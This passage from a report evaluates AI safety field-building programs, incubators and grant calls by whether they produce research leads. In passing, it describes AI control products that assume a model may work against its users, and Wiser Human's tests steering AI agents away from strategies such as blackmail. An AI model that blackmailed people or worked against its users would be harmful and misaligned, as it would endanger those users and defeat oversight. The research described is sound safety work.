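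The third cause was the teaching. Early sessions mostly covered two of Shimi's own theoretical ideas, along with feedback on what participants proposed. He would now begin with a quick tour of existing research, a determined effort to find holes in current models of alignment, and exercises in tracing how a piece of work could lead to a solution. Participants came to understand the problem in detail only late, and until then a lot of mentoring time went into making their ideas relevant. Shimi had planned to spend the first month on models of alignment and existing approaches, but cut the introduction to two weeks before the program began. That cut was probably a mistake, although a longer tour of existing research would also have taught more of the assumptions that Refine was meant to help people avoid.

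These explanations are plausible, but a single cohort of five can't confirm them. If one in five participants in an excellent program produced a radically new agenda, about a third of its five-person cohorts would still produce none, so 0 out of 5 is weak evidence that the method was bad.

Shimi also came to doubt the goal of recruiting people to find new directions, because it leaves the hardest questions, what would solve alignment and who is suited to doing it, to the next generation. He thought that could be the right choice when there was plenty of time, or for someone with no plan of their own. But he had a plan, which he was pursuing with his epistemology team at Conjecture, and he believed that nearly every other field-builder he knew was better at the job. This is a good reason for Shimi to stop, but a weaker one for nobody else to try. When a reader asked what gap Refine would leave,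 Shimi answered that MATS probably wouldn't reach people with very different backgrounds.

### What the participants did next

Leake came closest to the target. In April 2023, five months after the post-mortem, Leake's *Orthogonal* announced a nonprofit of the same name for agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and decisions are. Its main agenda was QACI, a proposal for specifying an AI's goal mathematically, and several researchers intended to work on it full-time. Orthogonal seems to have lasted, since allai.events' *Research Talks* listed a speaker in July 2026 who was working with it. Leake probably meets the four conditions for a research lead, although an announcement and an event listing are weak evidence of who directs whom. It is debatable whether the agenda is radically different, because Leake wrote that Orthogonal largely shared the view of AI risk held by MIRI,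 a much older institute known for agent foundations.

Gietelink Oldenziel has mostly built organizations. In October 2023, Timaeus listed him on its founding team, responsible for strategy and outreach. Timaeus had a $142,000 grant and was hiring research assistants to study how structure forms inside neural networks during training. The mathematician Daniel Murfet was its research director, so it is unclear whether Gietelink Oldenziel chose the group's research questions. *Announcing ILIAD* (Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2024) then invited researchers to a conference on theoretical alignment. More conferences followed, and Iliad is now an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment, with courses and fellowships.

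Since MATS fellows also co-founded Timaeus, an evaluator who counted the organizations that each program's alumni had founded would count it twice.

Linsefors was an organizer of AI Safety Camp until around its eleventh edition, when she took a break but stayed on as an adviser. She also mentored at the AFFINE seminar in 2026. *Refine*, by Ruby and Bagiński, catalogs posts that Chin and Bricman wrote during the Refine program. Chin asked whether AI safety could be treated like an ordinary engineering problem, and Bricman proposed ways to tie a model's internal representations to human ones. The posts show what they were thinking about in 2022, but not whether either of them later led other researchers.

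Shimi's score was accurate at the time, and may still be if "radically different" is read strictly. But it came too early to measure whether Refine's participants would become research leads. At least one of the five probably did, and another helped start an organization and a series of conferences. That is a high proportion, but some participants were already working in alignment before they arrived, and Shimi had picked all five for their resourcefulness. Leake might have founded Orthogonal without Refine.

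### PIBBSS and its affiliates

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, now Principles of Intelligence) ran a three-month summer fellowship that paired people from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy with alignment mentors. The organizers didn't ask fellows for a complete agenda, but they hoped outside expertise would lead to research directions the field had missed.

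PIBBSS's first fellowship, in 2022, drew 121 applicants. The organizers gave work tasks to about 60 and interviewed about 40. The program had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. Fellows received $3,000 a month and joined a six-week reading group on AI risk before they started. In their reflections on that summer, the organizers judged that at least six to ten fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. They also believed they had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had previously had little or no contact with AI safety. Six of the ten mentors who answered a survey called the fellowship a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done.

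A reader asked why the organizers had not linked to the research they praised. The organizers replied that much of it was unpublished because some teams had submitted papers or wanted to develop the work further, some had concerns about releasing it, and some projects mainly informed the mentor's own research. They offered to discuss a more detailed report with evaluators in private. Those are decent reasons, but readers still could not check the figure of six to ten, which was an estimate by the same people who had chosen the fellows.

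The organizers' criticism of their own program is more informative than its headline results. About half of the projects on agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds gained momentum. Projects that tried to apply other sciences to existing machine learning systems were less reliable, and mentors were less excited by them. The ones that worked mostly had fellows who already knew machine learning, and the organizers concluded that they had taught too little of it. They also thought fellows had shared too few results, partly because academic careers reward slow papers over quick posts, and that the program had attracted too few legal and political theorists.

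The organizers changed a lot for 2023, according to their retrospective. The 18 fellows averaged about three more years of research experience than their predecessors. They spent six weeks together in Prague, wrote three reports on their plans and progress, and presented their work at a public symposium. The organizers were much happier with the output, and this time they published a project list that readers could judge. It includes a published paper by Gabriel Weil on using tort law to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Readers can't check other evidence in the retrospective, such as one mentor's estimate that an unnamed fellow had a 20 percent chance of surpassing "everyone else in AI alignment".

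Eleven mentors supervised most of the 2023 fellows, but a handful worked alone. The organizers allowed this only when they were excited by the proposed direction and had evidence that the fellow could work independently. They thought it went well. In 2022 they had also suggested a program of six months or more in which people who could already work independently would develop new directions. In January 2024 they began hosting several full-time research affiliates, including some former fellows. The affiliates are better candidates for research leads than the fellows, but they also passed a much stricter selection.

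### The residency with Iliad

In January 2026, PIBBSS and Iliad started a six-week residency in London for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists, most of whom had PhDs or were close to finishing one. Residents received $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority, and worked with mentors toward a detailed research proposal. Iliad would then help them apply for 6 to 24 months of funding, either to start a research group or to support another project. Such funding is an unusually good target for a program meant to produce leads, because anyone can later count the grants and the new groups.

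Residents could choose from 35 suggested directions. The organizers marked 20 as more developed and possibly involving existing teams, and left the other 15 for residents to define. A resident could therefore meet the target by joining someone else's research.

The residency ended on February 13. A week later, Iliad replaced it with a month-long taught course, the Intensive, and a three-month mentored fellowship. Principles of Intelligence's *Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* calls the two programs an evolution of the pilot and says that three months would give fellows adequate time to produce substantial research. The organizers had evidently decided that six weeks was too short. They could not yet have known how many residents would win funding, so they must have based the redesign on what they saw during the pilot rather than on results against its stated target.

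Fellows still finish with a research proposal, according to Opportunity Desk. In August 2026, Iliad added three more cohorts of 11 to 14 weeks each, arguing that timelines are short and people should enter the field sooner. It said in *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* that it would choose applicants by their estimated mathematical strength. Mathematical strength isn't one of Shimi's four traits, and in 2022 he listed mastery of mathematics among the false requirements that discouraged good conceptual researchers. Iliad's approach makes sense for mathematical agendas, but a strong mathematician may be unused to choosing problems in a field with no agreed methods.

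### The AFFINE seminar

AFFINE's organizers did more than the others to remove pressure to produce anything. Their seminar ran from April 28 to May 28, 2026, in a chateau in the Czech countryside. They argued that funders and short programs reward quick, legible results, which pushes newcomers to accept an existing picture of the problem and work on its easier parts. Like many of the employers MATS interviewed in 2025, they also expected that choosing the right questions would matter more as AI improves.

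AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) requested $179,520 for a seminar of about 35 people, and up to $1.6 million in total to support about ten of them for a further 11 months. A private donor paid for the seminar. The organizers thought it very likely that no fellow would produce clearly promising research, but they expected to end up with more people who could think about the problem, explain it to governments, and start organizations when money became plentiful.

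Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research, objected that the plan didn't explain how people become good at it. In Mayer's experience, students avoided the hard problem by studying difficult but well-defined subjects, such as linear algebra. Mateusz Bagiński, the lead organizer, answered that participants had to learn the existing material to avoid known dead ends. The organizers would try to teach the harder skills too, but didn't expect most people to acquire them. Mayer later joined the seminar as a mentor.

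Thirty people took part. Mentors gave talks and workshops, but participants did most of the teaching, using an app to list the topics they could explain. AFFINE reported that participants were slow to believe that nobody would judge their output and kept trying to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. They had some reason to, since the fundraising plan had proposed choosing the most promising of them for a paid year. The organizers found that it worked better to say outright that the goal was ambitious theory and that they didn't expect serious progress within a month.

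A month after the seminar, participants rated how likely they were to recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. The organizers admitted that they couldn't measure how freely people had thought, which mattered most to them. They had scheduled too much and stated the mission too vaguely. Next time they wanted a curriculum that starts with the hardest problems and a regular mentor for each participant. They were planning another seminar and still hoped to run a longer fellowship.

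### Where the organizers agree

None of these organizers reported that a short program reliably produced new agendas, and most moved toward giving people more time. Iliad doubled the length of its program, PIBBSS took on full-time affiliates, and AFFINE wanted to add a year. They also concluded that new ideas are rarely useful until a person understands the problem in detail, so an outsider's perspective is evidently not enough, even in programs that recruit for it. Shimi wanted more early work on models of alignment, PIBBSS's organizers wanted more machine learning, and Iliad added a taught course.

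The post-mortems' agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because the programs had people in common. Shimi helped with the first PIBBSS fellowship, and Nora Ammann, one of its organizers, and a Refine participant jointly announced Iliad's first conference. Bagiński was a PIBBSS fellow before organizing AFFINE. The organizers have probably learned from one another's conclusions as well as from their own cohorts.

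Organizers notice things that surveys miss, such as participants trying to guess the hidden criteria at AFFINE, but they are evaluating their own work, often while raising money for the next round. PIBBSS's organizers had applied for funding to repeat the fellowship when they published their 2022 reflections, and AFFINE's were recruiting. Shimi, who gave the only score of zero, had already decided to do something else. Organizers who close a program usually have little to gain from writing about it, so the published accounts probably make such programs look more successful than they are.

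The organizers disagree most about output. PIBBSS's staff thought their fellows had published too little and credited written reports with improving the second year. AFFINE's staff thought the demand for output was the main thing stopping people from finding new questions. Refine set aside several days for writing blog posts, and its participants published plenty but didn't meet Shimi's target. Writing reports probably helps people who already have a good question, but it may push those still looking for one to settle too early.

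## Founder incubators and funders who recruit founders: the record of organizations

Programs that help people found organizations should leave a clearer record than programs that asked for new agendas. An organization has a name, a budget and usually a website, so an outsider can check a year later whether it still exists and who runs it. But founding an organization doesn't necessarily make someone a research lead. Many founders in AI safety sell software, run a fellowship or give legal help, and they can do these things well without choosing a research question or directing a researcher.

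### How an incubator works

An incubator usually helps founders find a co-founder, test a plan, raise their first money and make their first hires. *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, a funding request from Catalyze Impact, the nonprofit behind the London pilot, describes a three-month program for up to 20 participants. They would be researchers with a proposal for an organization and generalists who had managed projects or started companies. A panel of experts with differing opinions would assess the proposals. The budget was $635,000, including housing in London and a monthly stipend of about $2,400, which Catalyze admitted was low.

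Catalyze raised less than it wanted at first and ran an adjusted version of its program in the winter of 2024–25. According to Catalyze's *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open*, participants would spend November and December online, working on joint projects to develop their proposals and test whether they worked well together. Each pair would then decide whether to commit, and Catalyze would decide whether to invite them to London in January. There they would start building their organization and preparing to raise money, with advice from mentors.

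Most of the initial funding was meant to come from donors Catalyze had recruited. Catalyze's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network Join as a Donor or Investor* describes rounds of three to six proposals and suggests that $50,000 to $300,000 is enough to launch an organization. Donors can choose which proposals to fund themselves or leave the choice to an expert.

Hiring matters most for producing research leads, because a founder with no staff has nobody to lead, but it mostly happens after the program has ended. After the founder's salary and computing costs, $100,000 won't pay a second researcher for long.

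### Catalyze's eleven organizations

In March 2025, Catalyze introduced the eleven organizations from its pilot. The table groups them by what they set out to do.

| Organization | Founders | Main work | Money reported | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Francesca Gomez, Sebastien Ben M'Barek | Research on safeguards for AI agents | $15,000 in early donations | Paper in October 2025, more research planned |
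| Netholabs | Catalin Mitelut, Christian Larsen, Jamie Boyd | Research toward emulating whole brains, using mice | Seeking investors | March 2025 |
| Live Theory | Sahil | Research on new methods for studying AI risk | Seeking $100,000–$500,000 | March 2025 |
| Anchor Research | Diogo Cruz | Research on how AI agents behave over days or weeks | Seeking $50,000–$200,000 | March 2025 |
| Aintelope | A team from neuroscience and computer science | Research on alignment methods modeled on biology | Seeking $475,000 | March 2025 |
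| Lyra Research | Ronak Mehta | Automating safety research | $110,000, as Coordinal | Closed in 2026 |
| A company in stealth | Jacques Thibodeau | Automating safety research | Shared with Lyra | Joined with Lyra in 2025 |
| Luthien | Jai Dhyani | Software for controlling AI systems | Nearly $190,000 | Public talk in 2026 |
| TamperSec | Jonathan Happel | Tamper-proof boxes for AI hardware | Grants of unstated size | Hiring in March 2025 |
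| More Light | Jay Ready | Protection for insiders at AI companies | Seeking about $700,000 | March 2025 |
| AI Leadership Collective | Cecilia Callas, Rupi Sureshkumar | Fellowships for AI company staff | Seed funding of unstated size | Communications project in 2025 |

Five of the eleven planned to do research as their main work. Two more wanted to build systems that would do other people's research faster. Luthien and TamperSec were developing products, and the remaining two offered services or training. (Anchor Research is separate from the MATS track called Anchor.)

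Catalyze put finding a co-founder at the start of its program, yet at least seven of the eleven organizations listed a single founder in March 2025. Catalyze had hoped that three in five participants would still be working with a co-founder from the program four months after it ended. It hasn't reported the actual share, but the number of solo founders suggests that matching people was harder than Catalyze expected.

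Luthien had the best start. It raised nearly $190,000 from Catalyze's donors within two months of its founding, and Dhyani soon had enough money to continue for over a year. The nonprofit develops AI control, a method that assumes a model may work against its users and tries to limit the damage. Redwood Research, an older safety group, pioneered it. In 2026, Apart Research's *HackTalk* listed Dhyani presenting Luthien Proxy, a product that applies Redwood's approach to deployed AI systems. An undated funding pitch listed Dhyani as the only person at Luthien. Turning another group's research into a working product is valuable, but a founder who does it alone is an independent engineer rather than a research lead.

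Wiser Human raised far less and published sooner. Its founders tested whether methods that companies use against disloyal employees could steer AI agents away from strategies such as blackmail. It reported spending its whole grant on computing, mainly for 60,000 tests, and posted a paper on giving agents somewhere to report a conflict between their task and the rules. Its *Expression of Interest* describes plans for further safeguards. Gomez and Ben M'Barek evidently chose their own question, though neither seems to have had staff to direct yet. They had asked for $400,000, partly to expand the research team.

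Mehta and Thibodeau merged their two projects into Coordinal Research, which raised $110,000 from members of Catalyze's circle. Catalyze presented it as a nonprofit, but Mehta later reported that it had become a company and that donations made through Manifund, a site for funding projects, had been turned into an investment. The founders separated in October 2025. Mehta worked with another co-founder until January 2026, then continued alone. That spring, Coefficient Giving turned down a $1 million budget for a team to automate research replication, citing too little research experience, and Mehta wound the company down.

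Mehta had earlier told Catalyze that the program was necessary, saying "I cannot imagine a scenario where Coordinal would exist without Catalyze". If that is right, the incubator caused an organization to exist for about a year, most of which its founders spent on software and fundraising. A program can greatly increase the number of organizations while adding almost no research leads.

Other founders had started their work before they joined Catalyze's incubator. Happel had been working full-time on TamperSec since September 2024, before the incubator began, with support from other programs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker. In early 2025, Jonathan H advertised three jobs there, in electronics, embedded systems and business development. Sahil already had about four people spending much of their time on Live Theory's projects and wanted money to pay them. Both founders would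 probably have continued without Catalyze, though perhaps more slowly.

#### Catalyze's targets and results

Catalyze deserves credit for setting targets in advance. It wanted at least 30 percent of its organizations to raise more than $1 million each within a year, and at least four of their papers to appear at leading machine learning conferences within two years. When Catalyze reported on the pilot in 2025, it highlighted Luthien, Wiser Human and Coordinal, whose early funding totaled about $315,000.

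By March 2026, Catalyze had incubated about 15 organizations and reported that most had raised six or seven figures. This doesn't show whether Catalyze met the funding target, because six figures could mean as little as $100,000, roughly what Coordinal had. Catalyze has also moved from cohorts toward individual support for founders.

Participants estimated that the program had saved them 11 months on average, and 85 percent judged the London phase at least three times as valuable as what they would have done otherwise. Participants in Refine were also enthusiastic about it, although none of them had met its target.

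#### What money and survival establish

A founder who raises money has persuaded someone and normally has a budget. If the organization is still running a year later, the founder has probably kept control of that budget. A research lead must also have chosen the research question and have other people working on it, and neither fundraising nor survival shows that. Dhyani had a budget and more than a year's funding while working alone. Sahil had several people working on his questions before he could pay them.

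It is unclear how many of the eleven organizations still operate in late 2026. Luthien was active earlier in the year, Coordinal has closed, and for most of the others the clearest evidence is still the March 2025 announcement. Some have probably closed without announcing it, since founders who take a job elsewhere have little reason to publicize it.

None of the founders clearly meets all four conditions on the public evidence. Sahil comes close, as do the founders of Netholabs, who were already planning their third animal research facility and so presumably had staff. Cruz and the Aintelope team also had their own research questions and would become leads if they found the money to hire. A fair estimate for the pilot is zero to four leads, some of whom had started before they applied.

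### Why Rethink Priorities stopped incubating

Rethink Priorities used the opposite method in 2023, when its Existential Security Team designed projects and then looked for founders to run them. Ben Snodin, who led the work, described the results that winter in reflections he called low-confidence.

The team collected about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, and searched for founders for four. It ended with one founding team, due to start in January 2024 with about $65,000. According to Snodin, this took several people a combined total of roughly two and a half years of full-time work between April and December. The founders' project would be a training program to prepare university students for careers in US policy, rather than a research group. The original team also ran an advocacy project itself.

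Snodin estimated that five full-time staff with similar skills could launch about two projects a year. The team's earlier record gives little reason to raise that estimate. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* claimed success in "launching and/or supporting" four projects, including the AI research group Epoch. But members of the team had co-founded two of the four, so those two don't show that the team could find other people to start organizations.

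The team stepped back for three main reasons:

- **Money was scarcer than expected.** Funders took a long time to decide and were skeptical of incubation. The team couldn't offer founders a secure income, which may have put off the most experienced ones.
- **AI projects were hard for generalists to incubate.** Founders needed to know the field and the people in it, and to care about extreme risks, because a badly run project could do harm. Experienced entrepreneurs from outside were therefore less useful than the team had hoped.
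- **Strong founders were rare.** The team found few candidates with the skills it wanted, although it had completed only one full search.

Snodin also noticed that many ideas didn't need a new organization. A new research agenda, for example, might only need an existing team willing to take it on. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to produce research leads through incubators, because an established group can give a new lead colleagues, computing and payroll support, while a founder has to arrange all of these before the research begins. An incubator makes more sense for leads whose agenda no existing group wants.

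The argument about funding has weakened the most. Snodin expected funding to improve within a year or two, and Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety, security and field-building roughly doubled in 2025. Funders still often complain that suitable founders are hard to find, so that problem seems to have lasted. Snodin suggested several designs the team hadn't tried, including a 12-month contract for a promising person to explore an area and then launch something. GovAI's entrepreneur-in-residence post, advertised in July 2026, closely resembles that design.

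### Constellation's move toward founders with a plan

Constellation first ran an incubator for what it called "pre-idea entrepreneurs", who wanted to start something but hadn't decided what, and for teams still checking whether their idea would work. Admission was rolling, and founders stayed for four months, with a possible extension.

The Founders Residency that Constellation advertised for January 2027 requires applicants to have a "tested thesis", meaning a plan they have already argued over with people who know the area, often in an earlier fellowship. Constellation sends anyone still exploring ideas to Astra. It says that founders at that stage now have plenty of support and that established organizations can look after themselves. In its view, the hard part comes in between, when a founder has a plan and perhaps some money but few staff or contacts.

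The Residency hosts three to six founding teams from January 11 to July 2. It has no curriculum. Each organization can bring up to four people, who get desks, introductions to possible hires and funders, and regular meetings with a member of Constellation's staff. Around the fourth month, each organization has a review of what it needs next. Residents must average at least three days a week in the office.

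Constellation gives residents no money and takes no equity. It expects most teams to have funding already, and can introduce the rest to funders who make grants of $250,000 and up. It mostly contributes space and staff time, and has no financial reason to prefer companies that could make a profit. It says most residents are nonprofits.

This design probably helps good organizations more than the old incubator did, because founders can hire people they meet in the building. It will also make Constellation's results harder to interpret, since teams that arrive with a plan, references and outside funding are likely to survive with or without Constellation's help. Applications closed on November 15, 2026, so there are no results yet. When there are, the number of researchers each team hired during the six months will be more informative than the number of teams still operating.

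### MATS, Halcyon Futures and Seldon

MATS, by contrast, argued when it announced its Founding and Field-Building track that the field has more promising ideas than general managers to carry them out. In the terms MATS used in 2024, that is a shortage of Amplifiers. A fellow who fills this gap may build a useful organization around someone else's research agenda.

The track's first cohort ran from September 28 to December 4, 2026, and some fellows can continue for another 6 to 12 months. Mentors include founders and heads of organizations. One mentor expects fellows to spend a week or two choosing what to work on and the rest of the time working on it. A stream on AI assurance (checking that AI systems are safe and secure) builds companies around hardware, authentication and interpretability. Its fellows can propose a project or choose one from a shortlist. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit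 concerned with the interests of AI systems, mainly wants generalists for events, communications and operations.

Fellows in the same track therefore do quite different work. Some choose a problem and start a company, while others organize a conference around a mentor's priorities. Hardly any of the listed streams involve forming a long-term research agenda and recruiting researchers to it, though the assurance stream is open to machine learning researchers who want to apply their results.

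Halcyon Futures, which makes grants and invests in companies, runs one of the streams. Its founder and chief executive, Mike McCormick, mentors the fellows with two colleagues. They want fellows to arrive with rough ideas about AI safety, biosecurity or cybersecurity, explore the market and build something, and they promise these fellows full freedom over the direction. Generalists in the same stream get a more fixed assignment, which is to search Halcyon's database of thousands of contacts and match people with organizations that Halcyon supports.

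That database may be more valuable than the mentoring, which takes 45 minutes every other week, because a founder who has just raised money needs to hire quickly and a funder that already knows thousands of candidates can help. Halcyon also supports research more directly. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists it as a backer of the Alignment Project, which makes research grants.

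Seldon Labs (also called Seldon Lab) is a for-profit accelerator for companies that make AI more secure or check its safety. It invests in them at the start and helps with products, customers and later fundraising. Its first batch, in San Francisco, included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. Seldon said the companies in that batch had raised more than $10 million in total and signed contracts with xAI and Anthropic. It planned a second batch of 5 to 10 teams for January to April 2026.

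Those sums are much larger than the ones Catalyze's pilot reported, but Seldon picks companies that investors might want. When a commenter asked what difference Seldon had made, co-founder Esben Kran said that at least $565,000 of direct investment would not have happened without it. He also credited Seldon with the success of Workshop Labs' funding round and with blocking an investor who might have ruined one company's mission. The $565,000 is less than 6 percent of the money the batch raised. Kran was unusual in separating the two figures, and the gap between them suggests how much a total can overstate an accelerator's contribution.

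Kran added that Seldon had less influence on the companies' strategy, because their founders already had strong and usually good opinions. If so, Seldon found people who could set a direction and helped them with money, hiring and legal structure. A few of these founders may direct research inside their companies, but contracts and press coverage can't show that, since customers don't need to know who chose the research behind a product.

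### When the funder finds the founder

Coefficient Giving does some of an incubator's work itself, which its staff call active grantmaking. They define a project that would fill an important gap, look for someone suited to running it, and try to persuade that person to accept the money. Coefficient Giving says the founder can then reshape the project around their own strengths and views. The gaps include better specifications for how AI models should behave, software for monitoring dangerous behavior, and technology to verify international treaties on AI.

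Headhunting can reach people who would never apply to a fellowship, such as a security engineer happy in a well-paid job. The founder also knows from the start that a funder wants the project, which removes the risk of finding no funder, a problem that ends many young organizations. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team believed that earlier attempts had been a great success, but the recruiting post did not list the founders or their results. Headhunting takes far more staff time than assessing applications, so in late 2025 the team was hiring recruiters to do more of it.

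If Coefficient Giving has already decided which problem to work on and roughly how, a founder recruited this way begins by managing someone else's plan. Whether they become a research lead depends largely on how far they can reshape it. For example, someone hired to build monitoring software might find that the proposed approach can't work and replace it with their own research program. They will be more willing to do that if they believe the funder would still renew the grant.

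#### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, gives founders more choice over what to build. *Project Tailwind* describes a search for "philanthropic founders" who would build things that markets won't pay for. Coefficient Giving lists initiatives it would like to see but invites founders to propose something better. Besides the public call, it has arranged talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, direct approaches to possible founders, and pitch days with other organizations.

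| Stage | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2 million | 9–18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million–$20 million | 18–36 months | Launch and expand an organization |
| Scale | $20 million–$200 million or more | Not stated | Create a large organization or expand one with a strong record |

A founder whose idea is going well after three months can apply for seed money before the first grant runs out. The strongest applicants may skip the written proposal and have a short pitch meeting instead, and Coefficient Giving aims to decide soon afterwards. It encourages founders to budget competitive salaries for themselves and their staff. It prefers nonprofits but will consider public-benefit corporations, which are companies with a social purpose in their legal charter.

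The funding environment has changed considerably since March 2025, when nine of Catalyze's eleven organizations (all except TamperSec and Netholabs) were seeking a combined $3 million to $3.5 million. One mid-sized Tailwind seed grant would have funded all nine. A founder with $2 million can also hire several researchers at once, which removes the obstacle that left Dhyani and Mehta working alone.

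Large first grants are also risky. Someone who has never managed anyone could be responsible for a team of six within months, and staff who leave good jobs to join will suffer if the agenda turns out to be weak. Small grants limit that damage, but founders then have to keep fundraising when they should be doing research. Coefficient Giving's staged grants are a reasonable compromise if its staff are willing to refuse the second grant.

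Coefficient Giving also advises some people against founding an organization. It warns that the work will take years, and that an existing organization may have the expertise, relationships or access that a project needs. It recommends talking to people already working on the problem, and would consider paying for a new team inside an existing organization instead. This option addresses Snodin's observation that some agendas don't need incubating. The head of such a team could be a research lead with a budget and staff without being listed as a founder.

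Coefficient Giving has not published results from Tailwind, and the first ones will mostly be grant announcements. Even a founder who received money in October 2026 and hired a researcher the same day could not meet the twelve-month condition for a research lead before October 2027.

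## Grant records: open calls from 2023 to 2026

Unlike Project Tailwind, which seeks founders, most open calls in AI safety seek research projects. A funder publishes its topics and a range of award sizes, and applicants propose work that fits. Four of the largest calls since late 2023 offered roughly $90 million in total. None was mainly intended to produce research leads, but a grant can help someone become one. It can pay for a first hire, which gives the grantee somebody to direct, or for time away from a job or a degree. It is also evidence to later funders that someone competent has reviewed and approved the grantee's plans.

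Geodesic Research, a British nonprofit that began in July 2025, studies whether changing the data in a model's earliest training makes the finished model safer. Before it existed, its founders, Puria Radmard and Cameron Tice, won project grants of $210,000 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and $124,660 from AISI. AISI also provided computing worth about $500,000 for the first three months of 2026. By then the founders had enough computing but too few staff, and they asked for $450,000 on Manifund to cover six months. About $330,000 would pay three researchers, allowing Radmard to pause a PhD at Cambridge and join full-time. The rest would pay for someone to run operations. The request lists the earlier grants, so donors could see that two large funders had already backed the founders.

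Kyle O'Brien, who joined Geodesic through an AI safety fellowship called ERA, leads its main line of research but wasn't among the people who won those grants. Anyone who searched the funders' records for new research leads would have found Radmard and Tice but missed O'Brien.

### The calls and their terms

| Call | Opened | Money | Size of awards | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants (OpenAI) | December 2023 | $10 million | $100,000–$2 million; $150,000 for graduate students | Academic labs, nonprofits, individuals |
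| AI Safety Fund, second cohort (Frontier Model Forum) | Late 2024 | More than $5 million | At least $455,000 on average | Applicants with projects on set topics |
| Technical call (Open Philanthropy) | February 2025 | About $40 million | $50,000–$5 million | Individuals, academics, existing and new organizations |
| Alignment Project (AISI) | July 2025 | £27 million | £50,000–£1 million | Researchers based at universities, nonprofits or companies |

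OpenAI and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt partnered on *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which funded research on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The program particularly sought people who had never worked on alignment, and promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline. Each student grant was $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. A student with a research budget depends less on a supervisor's grants, and an individual with $2 million could have hired a small team. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a full list of winners, so outsiders can't count how many hired anyone. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, losing the staff best placed to judge whether a grantee deserved more money.

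The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, took a narrower approach. Those companies and several philanthropic donors started the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. For its second cohort, the fund requested proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and AI agent evaluation, and picked 11 from more than 100. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists four universities and seven other organizations, including Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio. Most of the project titles describe a benchmark, an evaluation or a monitoring tool.

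The nonprofit that had managed the fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so the Forum took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent problems. AI companies do need better tests, but a grantee who answers a narrow question gets little chance to develop a research agenda.

#### Open Philanthropy's higher bar for new agendas

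Applicants to Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) began with a 300-word submission. They could expect a reply within two weeks and usually a decision about two months after applying. Grants could cover computing costs, a project of six months to two years, a new professor's laboratory, or a new organization. Staff described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand.

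The call's start-up packages for academics came closest to an agenda program. They were open to new faculty and to people still looking for a faculty job. These people are about to choose their own research questions and recruit students, often for the first time, and their university will provide a salary and an office.

Open Philanthropy was more cautious about people who wanted to start something outside a university. It marked three of its 21 research areas as having a high bar, including "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence", which meant entirely new research agendas. New organizations, and new teams at existing ones, also faced a higher bar and more checks than other applicants. An unknown researcher who wanted to build a group around a novel idea therefore had to meet both standards.

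The funder said it chose these topics because its evaluators knew them best. That is sensible, because evaluators who don't know a subject will struggle to tell a good new idea from a bad one. But it also made the call poorly suited to finding the kind of researcher Refine had looked for.

Winners of this call are easiest to find individually. For example, Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, reposted a university's announcement that Huan Sun had won two of the grants. Sun was already an associate professor of computer science.

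#### The Alignment Project

UK AISI opened the Alignment Project with just over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropic funders. More partners joined later, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. AISI wrote on the Alignment Forum that it had deliberately chosen areas its staff thought the AI safety community underrated.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. They helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. About one in 13 applications won funding, and £27 million divided among the 60 projects would average £450,000 each.

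The conditions favor people backed by an institution. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limits the call to researchers based at universities, nonprofits and companies, which excludes independent researchers. AISI also pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones, and considers an advance only in exceptional circumstances. For a grant of £400,000 over two years, that means covering nearly £17,000 a month before being reimbursed, which a university can easily do, but a new nonprofit with no reserves might be unable to pay its first researcher on time.

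Two smaller AISI programs preceded the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI security, again paid in arrears. The institute asks Challenge Fund applicants for research that would not happen without its money (UK AISI, *Grants*). Few funders ask so directly whether the work would happen anyway, although applicants have an obvious incentive to say that they need the grant. The question also concerns the project, and a professor with a secure career as a research lead might still be unable to afford a particular study.

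#### Calls in 2026

UK AISI had said that the Alignment Project's second round would open in summer 2026. It later announced in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar program that year but expected to offer other academic grants.

Other funders opened calls in the second half of the year, but few of these would help a technical researcher build a group:

- Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, Tinker. Credits pay for experiments but not for people.
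- Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered money, office space and computing, with priority for projects whose members would work in person at its hubs in San Francisco and Berlin.
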